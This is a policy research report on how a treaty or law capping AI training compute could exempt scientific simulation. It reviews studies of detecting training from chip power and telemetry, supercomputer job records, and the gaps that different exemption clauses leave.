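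Even training data that seem to come from observations can involve a lot of simulation. NeuralGCM and AERIS both learned from ERA5, which ECMWF produced by combining decades of observations with a physical weather model. If data generation counted, the totals for both networks would have to include the operations used to produce ERA5. By contrast, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained a version of NeuralGCM directly on satellite measurements of rainfall, whereas earlier hybrid models had relied on detailed simulations. A developer who switched to satellite data could report a lower total even if the new network was better.

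### Counting nothing

If data generation never counted, developers could move much of the cost of an AI model into work they called simulation. The most effective way would be to have a large existing language model write the training text for a smaller one. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of simulated conversation, and the developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on all of it:

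- generation: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ operations
- training: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations

Training alone falls below the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Including generation brings the total to more than eight times that limit. If the developer also generated and discarded another 10 trillion tokens, the operations used for generation would double to 1.6 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's broader count, the new model would then exceed the threshold for systemic risk, provided the text was private.

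Better chips alone would not solve this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building verification into AI hardware, considers chips that keep a reliable log of their operations. It warns that a developer could falsify the total by bringing in the results of an earlier or parallel job as outside data. It proposes logging how much data enters the cluster, together with a hash, a short code that identifies a file's exact contents. The hash would not show how many operations went into a dataset, but an inspector could use it to match the dataset to the job that produced it, as long as the machine that ran that job had also kept a log.

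The loophole is largest when a neural network generates the data or when the model being trained interacts with the simulator. Saved results from a conventional solver are a much smaller concern. A network cannot learn to write code from a combustion simulation, however many operations the simulation takes, and a developer who trains a large network on the results still has to count the training. It therefore seems reasonable to count everything that runs as part of training, plus the operations neural networks use to generate data, and to exclude those that physical solvers use to produce saved output. Under this rule, NeuralGCM's solver would count as training compute, but the Frontier-E simulation would not.

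Developers could still try to pass off reinforcement learning as training on a series of separate datasets, for instance by running the wing simulator every day and training on the results every night. The simulator cannot respond to the network's actions unless the network is running too, so an inspector could look for jobs that load the latest weights before each day's simulation.

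## Experiments that detect training from power and telemetry

To apply any rule for counting training compute, an inspector must know which jobs were training runs. The inspector may have only the operator's word for this, and proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty depend on being able to check it. Three studies from 2026 tested whether electrical readings from a chip are enough to identify training. They detected ordinary AI training very reliably, but they included little scientific computing, and none reports a test on a full simulation code.

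### What training does to a chip's power draw

Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as inference (running a finished model without changing it), because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the extra energy this uses is a lasting clue, because an operator cannot remove it without giving up the training.

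The parameter update also causes a dip in power. Suppose one Nvidia H200 chip trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens at a time. By the rule of six, the forward and backward passes take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second at 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed. The update needs only about ten operations per parameter, less than a thousandth as many in total. But the chip has to read and rewrite 128 gigabytes of parameters, gradients and running averages, which takes about 50 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are mostly idle while they wait for memory, so the power drops. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this dip and found that it was the feature that most distinguished training.

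In a large cluster, the chips pause together to combine their gradients, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by roughly 30 per cent during each pause.

Simulations also have cycles, but these are often much shorter or longer than training cycles. A step of the heat simulation might take one of El Capitan's chips 3 milliseconds, while Frontier-E averaged 19 minutes per step and each adjoint simulation in the tsunami project took about an hour. Cycle length may therefore distinguish many simulations from training. However, it does not depend on whether a program is learning, and a simulation that switched between heavy arithmetic and memory access about once a second could produce a trace similar to that of training.

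### Detectors that learn from examples

Rahman works at MIRI, the organisation behind the draft treaty, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia. They recorded nine telemetry readings that Nvidia chips already provide, once a second: power, temperature, two measures of how busy the chip is, memory in use, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. They tested nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Their 1,404 runs totalled about 117 GPU-hours and consisted of 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work.

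They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then labelled each window as AI training or not. On runs it had not learned from, it labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the windows that came from AI training and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training.

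Rahman and Tajdari also ruled out a simpler test based only on how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. They measured 286 kinds of AI work that involved no training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Changes over time were much more informative.

The weakness of built-in telemetry is that the operator's own software reports it. Gargiulo and Kulp instead used a current probe that an inspector could own, clamped around the power cables of a single H200. It measured the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three types of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They recorded each model-task combination and each unrelated workload ten times, for a total of 930 recordings.

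Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on language models absent from its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55 per cent accurate. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256, so such fast sampling was unnecessary.

Deliberate disguise lowered detection in some cases in both studies.

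### A detector that learns only the declared work

Both of these detectors need examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that needs none. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the check flags anything that departs from it:

1. The inspector records the current while the chip does each type of declared work.
2. A program divides the recordings into five-second windows, describes each with 25 statistics and learns what is normal. It can then give any new window a score for how unusual it is.
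3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the threshold, at the score that only 5 per cent of those windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The declared work consisted of a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and periods when the chip was idle. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of time windows that contained undeclared training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

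The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the remaining half hour, when the chip was generating text. That test is too short to prove much, since a detector with a true rate of six false alarms an hour could also have raised none in that time.

| Study | Chips | Readings | Work unrelated to AI | Main result |
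|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, at most eight chips at a time | Nine types of telemetry, once a second | 185 runs, including 65 of scientific computing | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | Current, 10 million times a second | 25 workloads, mostly small programs | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | Current, about 200,000 times a second | Matrix multiplication, memory-heavy programs and periodic loops | Flagged at least 99.9% of undeclared training windows |

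### How little of the tested work was scientific

Scientific computing made up 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs, or less than 5 per cent. Their examples are fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and n-body simulations, which calculate the forces among a set of particles. The n-body runs are real simulations, distantly related to Frontier-E's gravity calculation. But no run used more than eight chips, so the tests did not cover the data exchanges between nodes that every large simulation needs.

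The 3.06 per cent false-positive rate also combines inference with all non-AI work. Inference accounted for 352 of the 537 runs that were not training, and many of the rest were cryptocurrency mining, video processing or idle chips. The rate for scientific programs alone could be much higher or much lower.

Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were mostly single operations that larger programs combine, such as Fourier transforms, sorting, copying memory, and multiplying by a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros). One was an idle chip. The list includes matrix multiplications in 16-bit and 8-bit formats but none in double precision. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of scientific programs and the detector had classified all of them correctly, it could still misclassify up to 11 per cent of scientific programs, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

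None of the three studies reports testing a PINN or the training of a surrogate model. The training examples were mainly language models and image classifiers, so what would happen with scientific networks is a matter of inference:

- AERIS, the large weather model, would probably be easy to detect, because its training consists mainly of big 16-bit matrix multiplications and synchronised updates. The detector would give it the same label as a chatbot, although the EU and state laws treat the two differently.
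- The PINN for Burgers' equation is so small that its update involves hardly any memory traffic and might leave no visible dip.
- A simulation of atoms that uses a learned potential runs a backward pass at every step without changing any weights. A detector that looked for the dip might correctly clear it, and one that looked for a repeating cycle might not.

The facility-power study by Kimpson and colleagues gives some support to the last of these worries. They generated artificial power readings for several loads and tested three detection rules on them. The rules classified a load that calculated gradients without updating anything as training in at least 97 per cent of cases, and a non-AI loop with a training-like cycle as training every time. They conclude that a power meter can detect a periodic schedule but cannot show that anyone is training a model. A typical simulation of atoms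 takes far less than a second per step, so it would usually not be mistaken for training in this way.

Some supercomputing projects have no single correct label. *The Recycler* (2026) describes a system on Frontier that trains a neural network on data from plasma simulations while the simulations run. The team planned to run the simulations and the training as separate jobs, but programs in different jobs could not use the machine's fastest network connections, and the scheduler could not guarantee that they would run at the same time. The team therefore combined them into one job. A detector that examined each chip might flag some and clear others, and a regulator would still have to decide how to classify the job.

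### From Nvidia chips to AMD machines

All three studies used Nvidia chips, whereas Frontier and El Capitan use AMD's. There is some reason to expect the methods to transfer, because Rahman and Tajdari's detector stayed above 99 per cent accurate when they tested it on a GPU model left out of its training examples. But that model and the other eight were all made by Nvidia. A detector trained on examples from a single consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so the variety of examples matters.

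AMD chips provide similar but not identical readings. El Capitan's MI300A combines the main processor and the graphics processor in one package with shared memory, so two of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, the traffic to and from the host computer, have no direct equivalent. Sampling can also differ. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) reports that Frontier's records contain each GPU's power every 15 seconds, so a 30-second window would contain two power readings instead of thirty.

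*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence from AMD hardware, although its purpose was to predict how programs respond to limits on a chip's clock speed rather than to detect training. The study recorded power every millisecond or two on the MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chip, and grouped programs by how often and how far they exceeded the chip's rated power. Unlike the detection studies, it ran well-known scientific codes.

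Scientific and AI programs ended up in the same groups. One group contained the training of an image classifier, inference with a language model, and three simulation codes: LAMMPS for atoms, LULESH for shock waves and LSMS for the electrons in metals. Most of the programs in this group used the chip's arithmetic units heavily.

A detector might still work on AMD chips, because Jain and colleagues compared only how much time each program spent at each power level, not the order of the levels. In their recordings, LSMS alternates between bursts of GPU use and near idleness in cycles of tens of seconds, while the language model's power changes much more often, which suggests that the order would help. A detector for AMD machines would need to use such patterns, and somebody would have to record enough real simulation codes for it to learn them.

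### What a 3 per cent error rate means on a large machine

A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent means that the detector mislabels about one in 33 windows of other work as training. To apply this rate to a supercomputer, we assume that every accelerator spends the whole day on work other than training, that the detector judges each one separately every 30 seconds, and that the error rate is the same for scientific codes on AMD and Intel chips. Nobody has tested the last assumption. Each accelerator then produces 2,880 windows a day.

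| Machine | Accelerators | Wrongly flagged at any moment | Wrongly flagged windows per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 37,632 | 1,150 | 3.3 million |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 1,360 | 3.9 million |
| Aurora | About 64,000 | 1,960 | 5.6 million |

Inspectors could not investigate millions of flags, but they would not need to, because a large training run lasts for days and occupies many chips at once. They could wait until most of the 20 windows in a ten-minute period were classified as training. If errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong, and Frontier would produce less than one false alarm a century.

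But errors may instead depend on the program, so that the detector gets the same jobs wrong however long it watches. Suppose a centre runs 1,000 jobs a day and the detector misclassifies 3.06 per cent of them in this way. It would raise 31 false alarms a day, and longer monitoring would not remove any of them. If one of the 1,000 jobs were secretly training a language model, the detector would probably flag it too, leaving the inspector with 32 suspects.

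The evidence suggests that errors depend heavily on the program being run. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. The version that had also learned from disguised training flagged every window in which a language model was processing prompts and none in which it was generating text. The other version flagged 2.4 per cent of the prompt-processing windows. Differences in how the two teams sampled the current may explain part of this result. In the facility-power study, all three rules had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on ordinary inference but flagged the non-AI loop every time.

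A regulator could reduce the burden by ignoring jobs below a compute threshold. Each of El Capitan's accelerators has an 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a job would need at least about 142,000 accelerator-hours to reach a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The whole machine supplies about 1.07 million accelerator-hours a day, enough for seven such jobs. If the detector wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of them, it would raise a false alarm about every five days, and an inspector could investigate each one properly. At a threshold of 10²² operations, up to 755 jobs a day could be large enough, producing up to 23 false alarms daily.

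The inspector would have to combine jobs that continue the same run, and would need reliable records of which chips each job used. Power readings are a poor substitute for those records because, on their own, they only weakly constrain how many operations could have been performed, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

Operators can also adjust the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's version gives a probability of training, so a computing centre could act only when that probability is high and disturb fewer scientists. The centre would then miss more training, and the published false-positive rate would no longer apply.

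### Declared work at a centre with hundreds of codes

Kimpson's check avoids one of these problems because nobody has to predict what forbidden training will look like, but it flags all unfamiliar work. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time, and their scores were in the same range as those for training. This is intended, because an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. At a scientific centre, the alarm would go off whenever somebody ran a program that the inspectors had not recorded.

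The check also flagged declared work that was missing from the recordings. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the check flagged all the prompt reading, even though it used the same language model on the same chip. A supercomputing centre may run hundreds of programs, and one recording of each might not be enough. Jain and colleagues found that MILC, a quark physics code, moved from one power group to another when they gave it a larger problem.

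Recordings also become less reliable over time. In a small trial, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation on one day. It flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run and 29 per cent of the same work on other days, so inspectors would need to record each program several times.

Recording the programs would take little machine time. If a centre recorded 300 programs with five typical inputs each, and ran each input in four 15-minute sessions on 100 nodes, it would use 150,000 node-hours, or about 0.2 per cent of what Frontier has available in a year. The greater difficulty is that scientists keep changing their programs, and a new version may draw power differently. If 2 per cent of 1,000 daily jobs differed noticeably from the recordings, honest work would set off 20 alarms a day. Inspectors would also have to be present for the recordings, since the check accepts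 whatever was recorded.

Longer lists of declared work could also weaken the check without anyone noticing. Kimpson used one set of recordings to learn what was normal and another to choose the alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle time, the threshold rose so far that the check missed all 188 episodes of training and raised no alarms on declared work. A centre with hundreds of programs could easily make this mistake. Kimpson recommends periodically testing the monitor with known training runs.

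Even a complete list might make training harder to detect, because each new code widens the range of signals that the check accepts. With only three types of declared work, the highest-scoring declared windows already overlapped slightly with the lowest-scoring training windows. Kimpson did not test how the check would perform as the list grew.

The check suits a centre that runs the same work every day. A weather service that runs one forecasting system on a fixed schedule could record that system thoroughly and investigate any other workload. A university machine with new users every week would be close to the worst case.

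A centre that trains surrogate models has to declare that training, and the check may then treat other training as normal. In one of Kimpson's trials, full training made up 7 per cent of the recordings used to teach the check what was normal. The check then flagged none of a separate full training run, though it still detected a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If a laboratory declared that it was training a weather model, inspectors might therefore miss the training of a language model on the same chips.

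## What records from working supercomputers show

At a public supercomputing centre, an inspector would have job records as well as power readings. These records list who submitted each job, which approved project it belonged to and how many nodes it used. They make it fairly easy to add up a project's computing, but are much less reliable for judging whether that computing was training. Nobody appears to have published AI's share of computing time on Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan or JUPITER.

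### What a centre knows about a job

Scientists who want a large share of Frontier or Aurora usually apply, months before their jobs run, to INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that awards 60 per cent of the available time. Panels of outside experts review the proposals over four months, and staff at each facility judge whether the projects are technically ready. For 2026 the programme received 143 proposals and accepted 75, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier. INCITE publishes a summary of each project that lists its investigators, machine and node-hours.

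Project members then submit jobs to a scheduler. They specify the cores, memory, graphics processors and time each job needs, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026). The scheduler records which nodes the job used, when it started and ended, and which project it belonged to. On Frontier, the prefix of the project identifier gives the project's scientific field. Sensors record power separately, so analysts must match the two sets of records by node and time. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* notes that Frontier's sensors take a reading every two seconds, which the researchers condensed into the 15-second records described earlier. A detector that used the original readings would have much more detail.

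Commercial cloud providers hold similar customer, billing and hardware records, but they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers ask customers to declare what large jobs are for, then check the declarations with automated classifiers. A public centre already has such a declaration in the research proposal.

An inspector could also use the project identifier in the scheduler log to find all of the many jobs that may make up one large run. Jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, can run for no more than 48 hours, so a month of training there would appear as at least 15 jobs.

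### Classifiers trained on labelled jobs

The best-known labelled collection of job records dates from 2022 and is described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 jobs on a university cluster and recorded seven readings from each graphics processor, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier, a random forest, used 60 seconds of these readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job used, and was correct 93.02 per cent of the time.

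That result used readings from the middle of each job. With readings from the first minute, the best random forest reached only 83 per cent, probably because many programs start by loading data in much the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that later researchers reached 95 per cent on the same collection when they sorted jobs into ten broader types.

Every labelled job was a neural network, however, so these results show only that a classifier can tell one network from another. Tang and colleagues planned to add other scientific programs later. They ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on one type of chip, which probably made the patterns more regular than those from real users' jobs.

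Another early paper, *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), describes a way to identify the programs running on a whole rack of computers from a single power sensor, without needing readings from each chip. The 2026 detection studies are the closest successors to this work, but they too used jobs that the researchers ran themselves.

### Job size and duration

Records from real users suggest that AI jobs differ from simulations in size and duration, but the differences vary. *Cross-System Analysis of Job Characterization and Scheduling in Large-Scale Computing Clusters*, by Zhang, Soundar Raj and colleagues, compared two clusters built for deep learning with two traditional scientific machines and one mixed machine. Jobs on the deep-learning clusters were typically much shorter and smaller.

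*Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that machine learning jobs typically ran 16 times as long as other jobs. The study covered 1.6 million jobs from 2021 and 2022 on Lisa, a Dutch national machine. Machine learning accounted for about 9 per cent of the jobs submitted but 39 per cent of the energy used.

| Machine and type of work | Median duration | Typical size |
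|---|---|---|
| Mira (US), mostly simulation | About 1.5 hours | Over half of jobs requested more than 1,000 cores |
| Philly (Microsoft), deep learning | 12 minutes | About 80% of jobs used one graphics processor |
| Helios (SenseTime), deep learning | 90 seconds | About 80% of jobs used one graphics processor |
| Lisa, machine learning | 6.5 minutes | 99.6% of jobs used one node |
| Lisa, other work | 24 seconds | 98.5% of jobs used one node |

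A computing centre's rules can affect its job records more than the kind of work does. *More for Less* (Zheng, Papka and Lan, 2025) compares the 2022 workloads of two Department of Energy supercomputers with similar hardware. Theta, which required every job to use at least 128 nodes, ran 23,911 jobs. Cori ran 2,349,370, more than three quarters of them on a single node. An inspector who judged what was normal for scientific work from one machine's jobs would misjudge most jobs on the other.

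The labels in the Dutch study also show how hard it is to count AI jobs. Chu and colleagues treated every job on a node with graphics processors as machine learning. They justified this with a log of the software libraries each job loaded, which indicated that more than 90 per cent of those jobs were machine learning. But the libraries they give as examples include Nvidia's CUDA, which simulations also use, so the true share may be lower. The shortcut was reasonable on Lisa, where only 51 of the 338 nodes had graphics processors, but it could not separate AI jobs from simulations on Frontier, where every node has them.

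### Arithmetic and power in everyday use

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent study of how real jobs use a supercomputer's chips. It covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025 and records which of the chip's arithmetic units each job used.

| Arithmetic units used | Jobs | Share of all jobs |
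|---|---|---|
| Double precision only | 33,675 | 44% |
| Matrix units and double precision | 13,721 | 18% |
| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% |
| Matrix units only | 4,463 | 6% |
| Matrix units and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% |

The double-precision group is probably almost all conventional science, since training rarely uses that format. An inspector could set those jobs aside, which would cut the list nearly in half. The jobs that used matrix units are harder to interpret because Perlmutter's A100 chips can multiply double-precision matrices on the same units that they use for training. Many of these jobs may be chemistry or materials calculations.

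Only 178 jobs made noticeable use of the ordinary FP16 units. That doesn't mean AI was rare, because training does most of its 16-bit arithmetic on the matrix units, which have a separate counter. Cankur and colleagues did not label jobs as AI or simulation, so nobody can use their data to check either inference. They also counted jobs rather than computing time, and 85 per cent of the jobs used one node.

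Power records from Frontier cover computing time but give less information about the arithmetic. Over three months, its graphics processors spent 49.5 per cent of their hours at 200 to 420 watts, which the researchers associate with programs limited by memory speed, and 19.5 per cent at 420 to 560 watts, which they associate with heavy arithmetic. These power bands are too crude to establish that training took at most about a fifth of the machine's time. In the researchers' benchmark, power peaked at 540 watts when the program balanced arithmetic with memory traffic and fell to 420 watts when it did almost nothing but arithmetic. Efficient training could therefore fall on either side of 420 watts, and a dense simulation such as Frontier-E could appear in the same band as training.

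Operators can monitor a large machine in more detail. Oak Ridge recorded more than 100 readings a second from each of the 4,626 nodes of Summit, Frontier's predecessor, throughout 2020. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that researchers used the data to study over 840,000 jobs. They wanted to understand power use and hardware failures, but the sampling rate matches the one Rahman and Tajdari's training detector needs.

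### How much supercomputer time goes to AI

Allocation lists are the best public evidence of AI's share of supercomputer time, but they give only a rough idea. Four of the ten awards that OLCF highlights for 2026 give Aurora time to projects clearly about AI. Together they received 3.85 million node-hours, or about 4 per cent of what Aurora could supply in a year. The true figure for AI-related projects is probably higher, because the highlights cover only ten of the 75 INCITE projects, and INCITE does not allocate 40 per cent of the computing time. At Oak Ridge, 30 per cent goes through another Energy Department programme and 10 per cent is at the director's discretion, according to Shankar (2025).

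A project about AI may also spend most of its time on simulation. The project summaries that INCITE (2026) published show how varied the mixture is:

| Project | Award in node-hours | Simulation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that target RNA | 1.3 million on Aurora | Quantum calculations of RNA and metal ions | Trains a foundation model on the results |
| Database of chemical reaction rates | 1.2 million on Aurora | Quantum chemistry for thousands of reactions | None planned, but others may train on the data |
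| Underground geothermal systems | 1 million on Frontier | Flow of water and heat through fractured rock | Controls the modelling |
| AbacusAurora | 510,000 on Aurora | 35 trillion particles in an expanding universe | None mentioned |

The RNA project would count as AI by its title, which contains "foundation models", although the quantum calculations might use most of its time. The reaction-rate project would count as simulation, even though one of its aims is to make better AI models possible. Under the counting rule suggested earlier, which leaves out saved results from physical solvers, only the training in the RNA project would count. The award does not divide the 1.3 million node-hours between training and quantum calculations.

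Much less information is available on El Capitan, because most of its work is classified. Zheng and colleagues say centres hesitate to share job records that might reveal classified or proprietary research. Classified machines do run AI, however. According to AIwire, Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and then installed OpenAI's reasoning models on it. Running finished models is not training, but outsiders could not check whether the laboratory had begun training its own.

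### AI training at national laboratories

Whatever the exact share, running on a public scientific machine is no longer a sign that work isn't AI. *Aurora* (2025) describes Argonne's tests of Aurora on simulation, data analysis and machine learning, including training an image classifier. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports experiments in training large language models on Frontier, Perlmutter and the Swiss machine Alps. Oak Ridge's list of highlights, *December 2025* (2025), includes a language-model project on Frontier for the nuclear power industry.

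Some of these awards are large enough to matter under a strict cap. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* describes an award of 200,000 Frontier node-hours to develop language models for public health surveillance. Each Frontier node has a 16-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the award would cover about 4.4 × 10²³ operations. If the team used the whole award to adapt one existing model, it would use more than four times the draft treaty's limit on further training.

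Another award gives a project on foundation models for materials a million node-hours on Aurora. At the speed the weather model AERIS reached on that machine, this would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the treaty's ban. The project will probably do far fewer, because few programs run as fast as AERIS and researchers usually divide their time among many smaller runs, but the allocation alone can't rule out that it will reach that total.

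The US government is now encouraging this work through the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025 and funds the use of AI in energy research, basic science and national security. The department chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the first year's total was 297, and the department had announced another $159 million for larger second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

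These figures don't show how much training the projects will do, since many may only use existing models or train small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the programme as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A treaty inspector would find that phrase alarming but could learn little from it about any single project.

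### What a dishonest user could hide

These records all come from a time when scientists had little reason to mislabel their jobs. Mentioning AI may even help a project win funding. Under a cap, somebody who wanted to train a forbidden model would have a reason to label the job a simulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this with bank customers who split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a report.

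A user can write a misleading proposal or rename a program, but can't easily change the scheduler's count of nodes and hours. This count is enough to catch very large training runs. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁴ training operations on Frontier would take about 450,000 node-hours. A team awarded a million node-hours for geothermal research would have to divert nearly half of them, and reviewers would probably notice that much of the promised science was missing. But 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, would take only about 4,500 node-hours, which is less than 0.5 per cent of that award and about as much as a team might lose to failed runs.

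An inspector would have to examine individual jobs to find a run that small, and even legitimate jobs do not always leave the same trace when repeated. *Democratizing AI* reports large differences in speed between repeated training runs on Perlmutter and Alps, even with the whole machine reserved. The suspected cause was network congestion or trouble with the file system.

Some jobs, like the plasma project on Frontier described earlier, combine AI training with scientific computing. *MOFA* (2025) describes a search for porous materials that capture carbon dioxide, which ran on up to 450 nodes of Argonne's Polaris machine. A neural network proposes new materials, simulations test them, and the program retrains the network on the most promising results. Some nodes do the training while the rest run simulations and other tasks. In a three-hour run, training was frequent at first but became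 occasional because it had to wait for new simulation results. The scheduler would record all this as one job from one project. An inspector who sampled a few nodes late in the run might see no training at all.

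## Ways to word the exclusion and the gap each leaves

A legislator who wants a compute cap to spare ordinary science can draw the line in at least six ways: by what a calculation produces, how it works, why someone runs it, who runs it, which chips it uses, or what its operator has declared. These seven calculations make a useful test:

- a cosmology simulation, Frontier-E
- weather data assimilation, in the ordinary 4D-Var form without a neural network
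- a PINN that solves one equation
- a surrogate model trained on simulation data, such as Meta's chemistry network UMA
- a climate model with a network inside, such as Google's NeuralGCM
- reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a company trains a general controller for robots
- a language model that a national laboratory trains on scientific papers, and that can also write, program and answer general questions

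The test assumes that the cap covers everything the clause does not exempt and that every calculation exceeds the cap's limit, although several are actually far too small. If the aim is to hold back general AI, the cap should apply to the robot controller and the language model but not to the other five. MIRI's draft treaty, however, would also restrict the surrogate and the climate model.

### Six clauses and seven results

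The method clause below shortens the definition of a training run in *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty. The hardware and declared-use clauses turn powers in the longer version into exemptions. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body restrict the numerical precision of chips to tell AI from other work. They also list operators' declarations and re-runs of declared work among its verification methods.

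| Line drawn by | Sample wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The cap applies only if someone will keep the parameters that a calculation learns and use them on new problems. | Illustration |
| Method | The cap applies only to a process that optimises the parameters of a neural network. | Shortened from MIRI's draft treaty |
| Stated purpose | The cap does not apply to computation solely for scientific research. | Illustration, modelled on the EU's exemption for research models |
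| Institution | The cap does not apply to universities, public laboratories or weather services. | Illustration, modelled on New York's exemption for universities |
| Hardware | The cap does not apply to a machine whose chips can do only 64-bit arithmetic. | Illustration |
| Declared use | The cap does not apply to work that the operator declares to be simulation, if inspectors confirm it. | Illustration |

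In the results, "free" means that the cap does not apply. Italics mark results that are wrong or uncertain.

| Calculation | Desired result | Product | Method | Purpose | Institution | Hardware | Declared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology simulation | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | *Depends on chips* | Free |
| Weather data assimilation | Free | Free | Free | *Unclear* | Free | *Depends on chips* | Free |
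| PINN | Free | Free | *Capped* | Free | *Depends on owner* | *Depends on chips* | *Unclear* |
| Surrogate model | Free | *Capped* | *Capped* | Free | *Depends on owner* | *Depends on chips* | *Capped* |
| Climate model with a network | Free | *Capped* | *Capped* | Free | *Depends on owner* | *Depends on chips* | *Capped* |
| Robot controller | Capped | Capped | Capped | *Free* | Capped | *Depends on chips* | *Unclear* |
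| Language model at a laboratory | Capped | Capped | Capped | *Free* | *Free* | *Depends on chips* | Capped |

No clause gets all seven right. The product clause comes closest, with two mistakes, both of which restrict science.

### Science that the clauses catch by mistake

The product and method clauses both catch the surrogate and the climate model, because each is a neural network that people reuse. Only the method clause catches the PINN, because its weights describe one solution and can't be reused for another problem. A method clause can avoid some of these mistakes by exempting a technique, as the European Commission does for machine learning that speeds up physics simulations. But a company could then describe a language model as a tool for faster simulation.

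Under the institution clause, whether a model is capped depends on who develops it. Argonne's weather model AERIS would be exempt and Meta's UMA would be capped, although AERIS needs about 55 times as many operations. The purpose clause may not cover routine work. A national weather service preparing tonight's forecast is providing a public service, which a court might not call research, and an engineering firm simulating a new wing is developing a product.

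The hardware clause would exempt nothing at present, since the chips in all five exascale machines can also do 16-bit arithmetic. If an operator locked El Capitan's chips to 64 bits, every job on it would be exempt, including the language model, which could still pass 10²⁴ operations in eleven days. Number format could also cause a problem in Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would count nearly all of Frontier-E's arithmetic but none of the 16-bit arithmetic used to train a language model.

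### AI training that the clauses let out

The purpose clause exempts the most AI. The laboratory can truthfully say its language model serves science, and the company can call its robot controller robotics research. Inspectors can examine a program or a data set, but they have little evidence of its purpose beyond what the owner tells them. Many projects also have two purposes. A model that helps chemists read papers could later write software for paying customers without further training.

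The institution clause has a similar gap, because companies and public laboratories work together. A company could send its researchers to an exempt laboratory, train a model there and take the weights back with them. The clause would need to forbid that transfer or cover any model that leaves the laboratory. Even then, the laboratory itself could train a model of any size, and the US government is paying national laboratories to develop AI.

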